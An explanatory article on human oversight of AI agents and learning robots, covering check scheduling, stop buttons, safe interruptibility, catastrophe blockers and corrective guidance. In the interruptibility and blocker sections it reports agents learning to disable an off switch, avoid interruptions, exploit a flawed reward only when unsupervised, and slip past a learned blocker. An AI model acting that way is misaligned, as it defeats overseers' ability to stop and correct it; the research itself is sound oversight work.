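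Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the time a schedule of checks is likely to take. In a simplified version, every step has the same probability p of being right, provided the steps before it are right. A check takes time c, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes d, and redoing one step takes r. Suppose the person knows that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

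$$T(i,j) = c + p^{\,j-i}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\big[(m-i)d + (j-m+1)r + V(m-1)\big]$$

The check always takes some of the person's time. With probability p^(j−i), all the new steps are right and only V(j), the time from step j onward, remains. Otherwise, some step m is the first wrong one. The person inspects steps i+1 to m, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the task continues from the last good step, m−1. The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. When Zhou and colleagues look for the best schedule, they also leave out the time spent explaining corrections, because the person has to explain every error no matter when it is found.

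V(i) is the smallest value of T(i,j) over all possible next checks j, and it is 0 after the last step. A dynamic program, which solves a large problem by first solving its smaller parts, computes these values backwards. It starts at the second-to-last step and uses each result to find the best plan from the step before, until it reaches the start. This produces a table of the best next check from any point. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can run again on the remaining steps.

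### A two-step example

The trade-off already appears in a task with two steps, with every cost set to 1. Suppose first that the person checks after each step, and let x be the expected cost of getting one step right. The check costs 1. If the step is wrong, the person spends 1 on inspecting it and 1 on the redo, and is then back where they were:

$$x = 1 + (1-p)(2 + x), \qquad x = \frac{3-2p}{p}$$

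When the agent gets each step right half the time, x is 4, so the two steps cost 8.0.

Now suppose the person checks only at the end, and keeps to that schedule after each repair. Let E be the expected cost. If the first step was wrong, the person inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole situation repeats. If only the second was wrong, the person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and a single step remains to get right:

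$$E = 1 + (1-p)(3 + E) + p(1-p)(3 + x)$$

With p = 0.5, this becomes E = 1 + 0.5(3 + E) + 0.25 × 7, so E is 8.5 and checking each step is slightly more efficient. With p = 0.9, checking each step is less efficient.

| Chance that a step is right | Cost of checking each step | Cost of checking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.62 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.08 |

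The two schedules break even at p ≈ 0.62, but that point shifts with the costs and with the length of the task, since a late check on a long task can mean repeating many steps. Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that spacing checks further apart works better when checks are slower, and when diagnosing problems and redoing steps are quicker.

The steps also don't have to be equally reliable. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which four steps in the middle succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for the steps after. The program placed its checks more densely around the weak steps, which a fixed rule such as "check every four steps" would not do.

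### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised an agent on three kinds of task, once with each schedule. The tasks were an eight-step shopping trip, a 12-step image edit and a 16-step cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with the single check to 229 seconds with intermediate checks, or by 13.54%. Thirty-nine people preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred the single check, and two had no preference.

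The benefit of intermediate checks depended heavily on where the error was. They cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. With a late error, the earlier checks find nothing wrong, and little would have needed redoing after the final check anyway.

Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent with fixed timing and planted errors modelled on mistakes real agents had made. That kept the comparison fair, but all the paired trials contained an error. Each participant had only one error-free trial, which had no counterpart under the other schedule. The 13.54% saving therefore applies to tasks that go wrong. When a task goes right, the extra checks only take time, so the average saving would be smaller with an agent that seldom fails.

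No group checked every step, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred that to the calculated schedule. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with randomly placed checks, ranging from very few to nearly one per step. Their schedule matched or slightly beat the best random frequency in all three tasks. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it tests the calculation more than the assumptions.

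One of those assumptions is that people always find the error when they check. In the earlier study, the eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those five, they could see that the result was wrong but not where it had gone wrong, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. When checks can miss errors, adding more checks helps less than the formula predicts.

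### Better agents and irreversible steps

The case for frequent checks is weaker now than it was for the agents that Zhou and colleagues describe. They cite success rates of 30% to 60% on multi-step benchmarks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are well out of date. In their user study, they set the success rate per step between 87.5% and 93%, so the agent had only about a one-in-three chance of finishing each task without an error.

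In their own simulations of a 16-step image-editing task where a check takes ten seconds, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when the agent's success rate per step is 70% or lower. Above 80%, the number of checks drops quickly, and at 99% a single check at the end is best. Such an agent still makes at least one mistake in about 15% of these tasks, but fixing mistakes afterwards takes less time on average than checking along the way.

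That holds only if errors can be fixed afterwards. The formula assumes the agent can correct every error with a known amount of work, which is wrong for a payment to the wrong account or a deleted file with no copy. Suppose the 12th of the 16 steps is a payment. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that something has gone wrong by then is 11%. A ten-second check just before the payment is worthwhile if it prevents a loss worth more than about 88 seconds of the person's time. At 99.9% per step, the threshold rises to about 14 minutes, which the loss from a large payment to the wrong person would easily exceed.

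The person also has to check an irreversible step before the agent takes it, whereas in the formula the person checks completed steps. The agent should show the exact action it is about to take, including the recipient and the amount. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work, but designers of agents that spend money or delete files shouldn't wait for that work. A success rate measured on ordinary steps is weak evidence of how often an agent gets a rare, high-stakes step right.

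### What people do while the agent works

The formula also counts the agent's running time as the person's time, as if the person sat and waited. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do during runs that take from seconds to a few minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But people often found the agent's log unreadable and felt they were wasting time. Eleven also switched to other work during waits and often spent longer on it than they intended.

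People could not tell how long they would have to wait for the agent. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the wait from the early part of a run, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the time. People who leave therefore have to keep coming back to check whether the agent has finished or needs them.

This affects when to check the agent's work. A check takes little effort for someone who is already watching, but someone who has moved on to other work must stop, return and remember what the agent was doing. In the two-step example, doubling the effort of a check lowers the break-even success rate from 0.62 to 0.41. Checking at the end then takes less effort overall, even for an agent that gets each step right only half the time.

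Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window that lets the user check on a running agent without stopping it. It lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the work so far. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, but the user can draft an instruction there and send it to the main agent later.

Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications with and without Sidecar. They spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without it and 13% with it, although the waits were about equally long. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, early enough to step in. But the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some participants felt rushed by suggestions that ran too far ahead of their own thinking.

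Many participants looked at Sidecar more than at the code, so time in the right tab doesn't necessarily mean good supervision. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more errors overall. The sessions were short, and five participants said novelty had contributed to their interest. Sidecar seems a promising addition for people who intend to stay and watch, but there is no evidence yet that it can replace a check before an important step.

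### A procedure for choosing

No study has tested all these considerations together. The following order puts the most expensive mistakes first.

1. List the steps that nobody can reverse, or can reverse only at great cost. The agent should stop before each one and wait for approval, however good its record is.

2. Compare the length of a step with how quickly a person can judge it. If steps take several seconds, the agent can wait for feedback on each one. If it takes several steps a second, let it run, spread each click over a window that fits people's reactions, and put the checks between attempts. A fast robot has to rely on its low-level controller to keep each movement safe.

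3. Estimate the error rate of each remaining step and the time it takes to check, diagnose and redo it. Use records of real runs if possible. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought shopping was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. The dynamic program can then place the checks. Without good records, start with frequent checks and remove those that seldom find anything.

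4. Find out where the person will be. Someone who is watching can supervise an agent that runs continuously and slows down when it is unsure. Someone doing other work needs fewer checks and a notification for each. If nobody is available, the agent can continue through reversible steps, as long as redoing them is cheap, and must hold at the first irreversible one. A learning agent can also keep training on a model of the person's earlier feedback, as GUIDE, the system that *Pref-GUIDE* extends, does. But if that model is wrong, nobody is there to notice.

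5. Update the estimates when the agent changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and adding each observed success or failure. A prior worth nine successes and one failure gives an estimate of 90%, and ten more successes raise it to 95%. A learning agent needs more caution, because its old record describes a policy it no longer follows. Its error rate also includes deliberate experiments, so it can fall simply because the agent explores less.

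Under this procedure, the peg-inserting arm, which receives ten commands a second, runs continuously during each five-second attempt, with a check between attempts. An agent that books a trip can search and compare hotels without interruption, perhaps with one check on the dates, because wrong dates would make the later steps useless. It should then show the final booking and wait for approval before it pays.

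## Stopping the agent without distorting what it learns

An arm that runs between checks can do damage, so the person needs a way to stop it mid-attempt.

### What a stop must specify

A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels another five centimetres while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the controller first finishes the current command, which lasts a tenth of a second, the arm can travel up to five centimetres more. That is enough to hit a hand, so a physical stop should start the braking at once, without waiting for the command to finish.

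A program that works on files and accounts is idle between commands, so it can be stopped there cleanly. Aborting it halfway through a command can leave a file incomplete. Of the two options Feng and colleagues mention, finishing the current step is therefore usually better for such a program, as long as the step is short. Stopping a command that deletes thousands of files still requires a forced abort.

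| Decision | Robot arm in motion | Program that issues commands |
|---|---|---|
| When the stop takes effect | At once, with controlled braking | After a short command, or at once if the command is long or harmful |
| State after the stop | Still, and not pressing on anything | Files and accounts consistent, with a record of the last finished command |
| Actions already sent | The controller clears the movements in its queue | The program cancels what it can and lists requests that may still go through |
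| What the learner stores | The halt, marked as the person's action | Usually just a note that the user stopped the run, because the weights are fixed |

Cutting the power to a robot arm isn't always safe. An arm without brakes may sag or drop what it holds, while one that rigidly holds its position may keep pressing the peg into the rim. When the agent is a program, the difficulty is more often a request it has already sent. A bank may carry out a payment after the agent has halted, so the interface shouldn't show the task as stopped until the program has checked whether the payment went through.

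The stop also has to work while the agent is busy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with graduated steps from slowing and pausing to full termination. A language model that directs a robot, for example, typically starts a movement and waits for the result before it reasons again, so it can't react to a person who reaches in during the movement.

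*Tripwire* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a small monitoring program each time it starts a movement. The program runs during the movement and halts it if, for example, a person comes close. In 168 simulated scenes where a person disturbed the robot, the safety rate with the strongest robot policy was 81.3%, up from 61.3% when the same model worked in turns. About one run in five was still unsafe, so such a monitor can supplement a person's stop button but can't replace it.

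### The agent's memory after a stop

Some policies carry a memory from step to step, and a stop can disturb that memory even if the robot is physically fine. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that had to fly through traffic. The drone could see its destination for only five steps in every 45, so it needed to remember where it was going. When a supervisor took over the steering, the policy's memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen.

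Conrad and colleagues separated the effect on memory from the effect on the flight path by copying the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one. The later collision rate rose by 4.6%, although the position and surroundings stayed the same. One long interruption did more harm than several short ones. In 48% of pairs with a single 20-step override, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded, compared with about 30% of pairs with four five-step overrides.

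Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also erased information the drone still needed. It worked better to give the policy two extra inputs: the action it had proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. Three network designs that used these inputs cut collisions after the override from 15% to between 4% and 6%. They also helped when a human operator steered the drone, but only one operator took part.

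A halted arm is easier to handle than a drone that keeps flying. If nothing in the scene has changed, the designer can probably freeze the policy's memory when the arm stops and resume both together. If somebody has moved the peg during the halt, the policy needs fresh observations before it acts.

### Safe interruptibility

Stopping an agent can teach it something nobody intended, even when the stop works properly. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Because the robot earns nothing on those trips, it may learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes fetched.

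Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that it doesn't count as part of the task. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts. The initiation function I(s) gives the probability that a stop signal applies in state s. The interruption policy π^INT determines what the agent does when stopped, such as standing still. The number θ_t is the probability that the agent obeys the signal at time t. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, it chooses action a with probability

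$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 under which its ordinary policy becomes optimal in the limit for the task without interruptions. Such an agent obeys interruptions, but in the long run it chooses its other actions as if it would never be interrupted again.

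### A direct route and a detour

Suppose a robot arm can carry a part along a direct route or take a detour. No move earns an immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route leads to a state where continuing is worth 10 and halting is worth 0, and a person stops the arm there half the time. The detour is worth 6.

Sarsa's target depends on what the arm really does next, so for the direct route it is 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the arm goes on and 0 when the person halts it. The average is

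$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 4.5$$

which is less than 6, so Sarsa learns the detour. With a general stop probability p, Sarsa values the direct route at 9(1 − p), so it switches to the detour once the person stops the arm more than a third of the time.

Q-learning's target instead uses the value of the best next action, which is to continue, so the direct route is worth 9 no matter how often the person presses the button. The arm keeps taking the direct route and still stops when told to. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

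They also repaired Sarsa with a small change, calling the result Safe Sarsa. The arm still halts, but the update uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the halt. Once that policy has learned to go on, the target is 9 again.

Q-learning's result depends on an accurate record in the replay buffer. If the buffer shows that the arm chose to go on and then got nowhere, the agent again learns to treat the stop as part of the task. Going on looks worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, or 5 on average, so the value of the direct route drops to 4.5 even under Q-learning.

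| What the buffer holds for the stopped step | Q-learning's value for the direct route | Route learned |
|---|---|---|
| The halt, as the action taken | 9 | Direct |
| Nothing | 9 | Direct |
| The agent's own choice, with the stopped outcome | 4.5 | Detour |
| The agent's own choice, with a penalty of 1 | 4.05 | Detour |

### When the agent should learn from a stop

The detour is sometimes the better behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and that the stop has nothing to do with the task. But a person might stop the arm because its direct route passes close to their hands, which the reward function doesn't take into account. A Q-learning arm that stored only the halt would head for their hands every time, and they would have to press the button each time.

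Robot systems often treat an intervention as criticism. RLIF, for example, penalizes the step before the intervention. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several ways to record a step in which a safety system replaces the agent's action, and recording the agent's own action with a penalty worked best. That makes sense because a replacement there means the action was unsafe. But a person may stop a robot for a reason unrelated to its action, such as to answer the phone.

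*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a method for a robot hand in which a separate part of the network predicts when the operator is likely to intervene, and the policy learns to avoid those situations. The prediction is not included in the reward, because the operator's habits would then spread through the value estimates.

The simplest solution is probably to give the person a button that halts the robot without teaching it anything, then ask whether the stop was a correction. The Co-Explorer already separated commands that move the agent from feedback that trains it, and a stop can work the same way.

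### What the guarantee requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and actions, a way to get from any state to any other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Stops can violate the last assumption. If the person halts the arm every time it reaches the far end of the bench, the arm never continues from there, so Q-learning can't correct its initial estimate of the value of continuing.

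This is why θ_t starts below 1. In one schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions, the agent ignores a stop signal with probability c′/√n after n visits to a state, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1, the agent ignores 10% of signals after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. With a smaller c′, the agent obeys more reliably but learns more slowly about states where people always stop it.

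Nobody should build an emergency stop that the agent sometimes disobeys, but the agent only has to disobey where it would otherwise be stopped every time. In the route example, the person lets the arm pass half the time, so it can obey every stop and still learn what lies beyond. If a place is too dangerous to enter even once, the designer can use a simulation or accept that the agent won't learn about it.

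The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it puts no bound on how distorted the values are after 41 minutes of training. A person who intervenes often can shape which states the agent has learned about by then. Neural networks make this worse, because an update for one state also changes the values of others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest replaying experience from long uninterrupted stretches more often, but do not test the idea.

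Deleting every interrupted episode to keep the data clean can introduce a new bias. In an example from *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an agent chooses between option a, worth γ/3, and option b, worth γ/2. Interruptions occur only in the less rewarding episodes that follow a. If the designer deletes those episodes, the agent estimates from the rest that a is worth 2γ/3. It then switches to a, the worse option, and is interrupted more often than before.

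### Which algorithms adapt to stops

Safe interruptibility depends on whether an agent's update uses the next action its policy chose or the one actually carried out, rather than on whether the agent learns off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which covers any situation where those two actions may differ, whether because of a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. The repaired Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is on-policy, yet it eventually learns the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

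Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, take interruptions into account more fully than ordinary Sarsa, because they maximize the reward the agent actually receives, including the effects of interruptions. Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in a task with a flawed reward, where the agent could work in a simulation or in reality. Doing the job properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one more point in either. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor replaced the agent's action in reality with an abort that lost the agent 3 points.

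Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and triggered the abort every time. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for 1 point. The evolution strategy learned to do the job properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned it 3 points. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt write that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are arguably the most desirable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

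An agent that counts stops as lost reward may learn to prevent them, and in another of their tests, ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable an off switch. But Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did badly in a test where moving over a bottle of whisky earned a small reward and made later actions unreliable. Both learned to take the whisky because their updates assumed that the policy would stay in full control. That assumption is useful when the agent is being stopped, but harmful when the agent's own actions can damage its control.

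The designer can sometimes handle both stops and motor faults correctly by recording them differently. The buffer should hold the executed action for a stop. If the motor is faulty, it should hold the action the agent chose and what actually happened, so that the agent learns to protect the motor.

### Several agents at once

When several agents learn together, one can also adapt to stops aimed at another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for arriving sooner, so Bob's car learns to drive too close, which leaves Adam afraid to use his brake.

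Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this, because Bob's car is never interrupted itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set a different requirement, *dynamic safe interruptibility*. Agents must keep exploring, and given the current values, states and actions, the probability of interruption must not affect the next update. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent sees all the others' actions and learns a value for each combination of actions, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large.

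Agents that learn only about their own actions need a signal when any agent in the group is interrupted, so that they can leave those steps out of their learning. Unlike deleting whole episodes, this provably removes the bias if the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state and actions. A person who presses the stop button after seeing a part slip breaks that condition, because the press depends on how the step turned out.

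### Blocking catastrophic actions

A person can also check each action before the agent carries it out, which matters when a single mistake is unacceptable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each catastrophic choice. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

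| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. But Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a single well-timed action could prevent, so the human overseer needed no skill at the game. A mistake that leads to catastrophe hundreds of frames later would be much harder to block.

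An agent that keeps exploring will also find the blocker's mistakes, as happened in the game Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the easy first level and collect more points. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another: it ran along the top of the screen into the corner and waited there for its pursuer. The blocker had probably seen too few examples like that. Twenty minutes of correcting labels in the training data reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

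Large penalties without a blocker did not stop agents from causing catastrophes either. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and its random choice of actions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent kept forgetting the danger as it learned other things, so a blocker must stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

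They estimated the person's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoids most catastrophes might produce only one in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days. A safer agent therefore makes the blocker harder to train, unless somebody stages the dangerous situations on purpose.

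### Since 2025

Faster learning has removed part of this problem. The Atari agents needed millions of frames, but one person can watch the whole training of a robot arm that learns a task in 41 minutes. Recent work is mostly aimed at reducing the effort of watching.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a rule for when the robot should ask for help. After 5,000 steps, the robot performed about as well as one under continuous supervision, and it asked for help less often than two earlier methods did. But the expert in these tests was another program, which is always ready to respond, unlike a person who has turned to other work.

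*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model to intervene during training. The model detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it toward promising situations from past interventions. On real manipulation tasks, this raised success rates and substantially reduced the number of human interventions. The paper concludes that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem in this kind of training than catastrophic failure. That is plausible for an arm handling small objects on a bench, but it may not hold for a car or a drone, where one failure can outweigh all the time saved.

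Missing some cases is acceptable for a model that rescues a stuck robot, but not for one that blocks catastrophic actions. None of these results shows a learned overseer that catches every dangerous action from an agent that is still exploring. The successor system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets the learned model decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as an external safety backstop.

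## Redirecting the agent: guidance, one-step undo and takeover

Stopping an agent prevents a bad move but doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. People can redirect it with more or less detailed guidance. A plain "no" rejects one action, and an undo also sends the agent back a step. Pointing at an object narrows the agent's next choice, and naming an action determines it. In a takeover, the person chooses every action until they hand back control. More detailed guidance requires more attention and skill from the person, and it helps only if their choices are good.

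### Rewards that pointed forward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Their game, Sophie's Kitchen, has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. The robot can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. One correct recipe takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

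The agent, Sophie, used Q-learning, and people trained it with a mouse. Dragging up or down sent a reward between −1 and 1. People could also click on an object to mark the reward as being about it. The mark did not affect learning and only showed the researchers what people meant. The instructions described all these messages as feedback and explained that people could not tell Sophie what to do.

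Many of them tried to guide Sophie's next action with rewards anyway. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Both start every attempt there, so the reward can't have been praise for progress. These people most likely wanted Sophie to pick up the object next.

Q-learning credits such a reward to the robot's last action. If Sophie has just put the spoon down, a reward meant as a hint about the bowl raises the value of putting the spoon down, which could teach the agent a pointless habit. At the learning rate of 0.3, one full reward adds about 0.3 to that value, while the penalty for each ordinary step was only 0.04.

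People gradually noticed that object rewards had no special effect, and many stopped using them. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

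### A separate channel for guidance

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) gave people a separate signal for hints: they could right-click an object to put a yellow square on it. Before each action, the agent now waited 1.5 seconds for a square. If one appeared, the agent picked at random from the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as usual. Guidance changed which actions the agent tried, and Q-learning still updated their values from people's rewards and punishments.

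Thomaz first tested the idea herself by training ten agents with guidance and ten without, on a shortened task and with a fixed routine for giving feedback. She then compared ordinary players who could give both guidance and feedback with others who could give only feedback.

| Measure | Reduction with guidance, Thomaz as trainer | Reduction with guidance, ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 30% | 48.8% |
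| Actions needed | 39% | 54.9% |
| Failed attempts | 48% | 37.5% |
| Failures before the first success | 45% | 41.2% |
| Different states visited | 40% | 49.6% |

Ordinary players without guidance needed 816 actions on average, so a 54.9% reduction leaves about 368. The saving in time is smaller, because the guided agent paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the unguided agent didn't pause, guidance shortened training only where an action otherwise took more than about 1.2 seconds. Guidance would be worth having on a robot whose failures break things, even if it saved no time.

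Guidance also takes effort, and people can't see when the agent needs it. In another version of the game, Sophie looked at the objects it was considering before it acted. People then gave more guidance when it had many options and less when it had few. Peng and colleagues drew feedback to uncertain moments by slowing their agent down, which takes more time than having it look at objects.

### Undoing the last step

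When a user dislikes an action, an ordinary learner lowers that action's value and continues from wherever the action left it. The first users of Scurto's sound-design agent found this frustrating and wanted a way to undo moves. Thomaz made undoing part of how an agent, Sophie, responded to criticism. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action was reversible, Sophie's next action reversed it. For example, she turned right after turning left, or put down an object she had just picked up. The rule didn't apply to using an ingredient, because she couldn't take flour back out of the bowl. The negative reward still lowered the action's value.

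Thomaz put the game on the web, where 97 people played with either the ordinary agent or the undoing one. The undoing agent averaged 4.37 failures during training, 37% fewer than the ordinary agent's 6.94, and had 40% fewer failures before its first success. It also visited significantly fewer states.

The evidence that it learned faster is weaker. It needed 12% fewer actions in total, with p = 0.09 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. Undo clearly made training safer in this game but may not have shortened it much.

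One-step undo can prevent failures because a disaster in the kitchen takes several steps, such as picking up the eggs, turning to the oven and putting them in. If someone objects when Sophie picks up the eggs, the undoing agent puts them down, while the ordinary agent is still holding them and may well turn to the oven next.

A person who says "no" doesn't always want the agent to go back. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback concerns both the past and what should happen next, which varies. Leonardo, a humanoid robot that Thomaz also worked with, learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. If a person criticized its attempt, Leonardo treated the attempt as incomplete and expected the person to lead it through the remaining steps. Undoing the attempt would have thrown away correct work. With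 a separate undo button, like the Co-Explorer's command for going back, the agent doesn't have to guess whether the person wants it to undo something.

One-step undo suits slow agents. If an agent makes ten moves a second, it will have made several more by the time a person reacts to a bad one, so reversing only the latest move hardly helps. The agent would have to reverse several moves or return to a saved checkpoint.

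### An agent that asks before it goes on

The agent can also start the exchange. In *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters* (2016), Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues simulated an arm that had to reach a target and could ask a teacher about its last move. If the teacher rejected the move, the arm undid it and tried another. The arm updated its values only after a move it kept, whereas Sophie also learned from the rejected action.

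Instead of a human teacher, Stahlhut and colleagues used a rule that rejected any move that took the hand farther from the target. They tested arms with one, two and three joints, each with 22 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and ran each combination ten times.

With one joint, asking made almost no difference. With two or three joints, the learner that could ask was faster under every combination of settings, and it did well under some settings where the ordinary learner learned almost nothing. Under the best settings, though, the two were about equally fast. Asking therefore mainly protected against badly chosen settings, which is useful on a real robot because each trial of new settings takes hours.

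With a two-joint arm, the learner benefited from asking after only 10% of its moves, and most of the gain came by 30%. With a three-joint arm, it needed to ask more often. Stahlhut and colleagues never let the learner ask after every move, because the teacher was sometimes wrong. An arm sometimes has to move away from its target to get around its joint limits, and a learner that always obeyed this teacher would never have found the way.

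The comparison counts training episodes, so rejected moves don't add to the total. A real arm would have to make each of those moves and then reverse it, with a person watching. The simulation results support asking occasional questions about moves the arm can easily reverse, but they give little evidence of how many questions a person would put up with.

### Judging an action or naming one

A person who knows the right action can tell the agent what it is. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, call this *informative* advice and a judgement of the last action *evaluative* advice. They compared the two on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Knox and Stone also used. Ten students told the agent whether its last action was right, and ten others told it to accelerate left or right. None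 of the twenty had experience with machine learning. They had about half a second per step to press a key and could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they had had enough.

Students who named actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as students who gave yes-or-no advice, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the yes-or-no advice was right at most slightly more than half the time, close to what random key presses would achieve.

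Bignold and colleagues think the cause was delay. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is still good advice one step late. "Wrong" refers to one particular action, and an untrained agent has often taken a different one by the time the judgement arrives. The design made this problem worse by crediting each judgement to a single step instead of using a window of several seconds, as TAMER does. A fairer test would give the judging group that window.

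Informative advice can also carry more information, since choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits and a yes or no conveys one. But both groups here had two keys, so each press conveyed at most one bit, and something else must explain the difference in accuracy.

Students who named actions also felt that the agent followed their advice better, but that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of this result, instead of the usual 0.05. The difference in accuracy is significant at either threshold (p < 0.001).

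All the students had heard the solution before they started. Someone who doesn't know the best move can't recommend it, but can often still recognize a bad result. An interface can therefore let people give both advice and judgements, as long as the agent uses advice to choose its next action and applies judgements to its recent actions.

### Takeover, from noticing to storing

Naming single actions is too slow for a robot arm that receives ten commands a second, so trainers take over the controls instead. They do this in HIL-SERL, for example, a system that learned to insert memory cards and plug in USB connectors.

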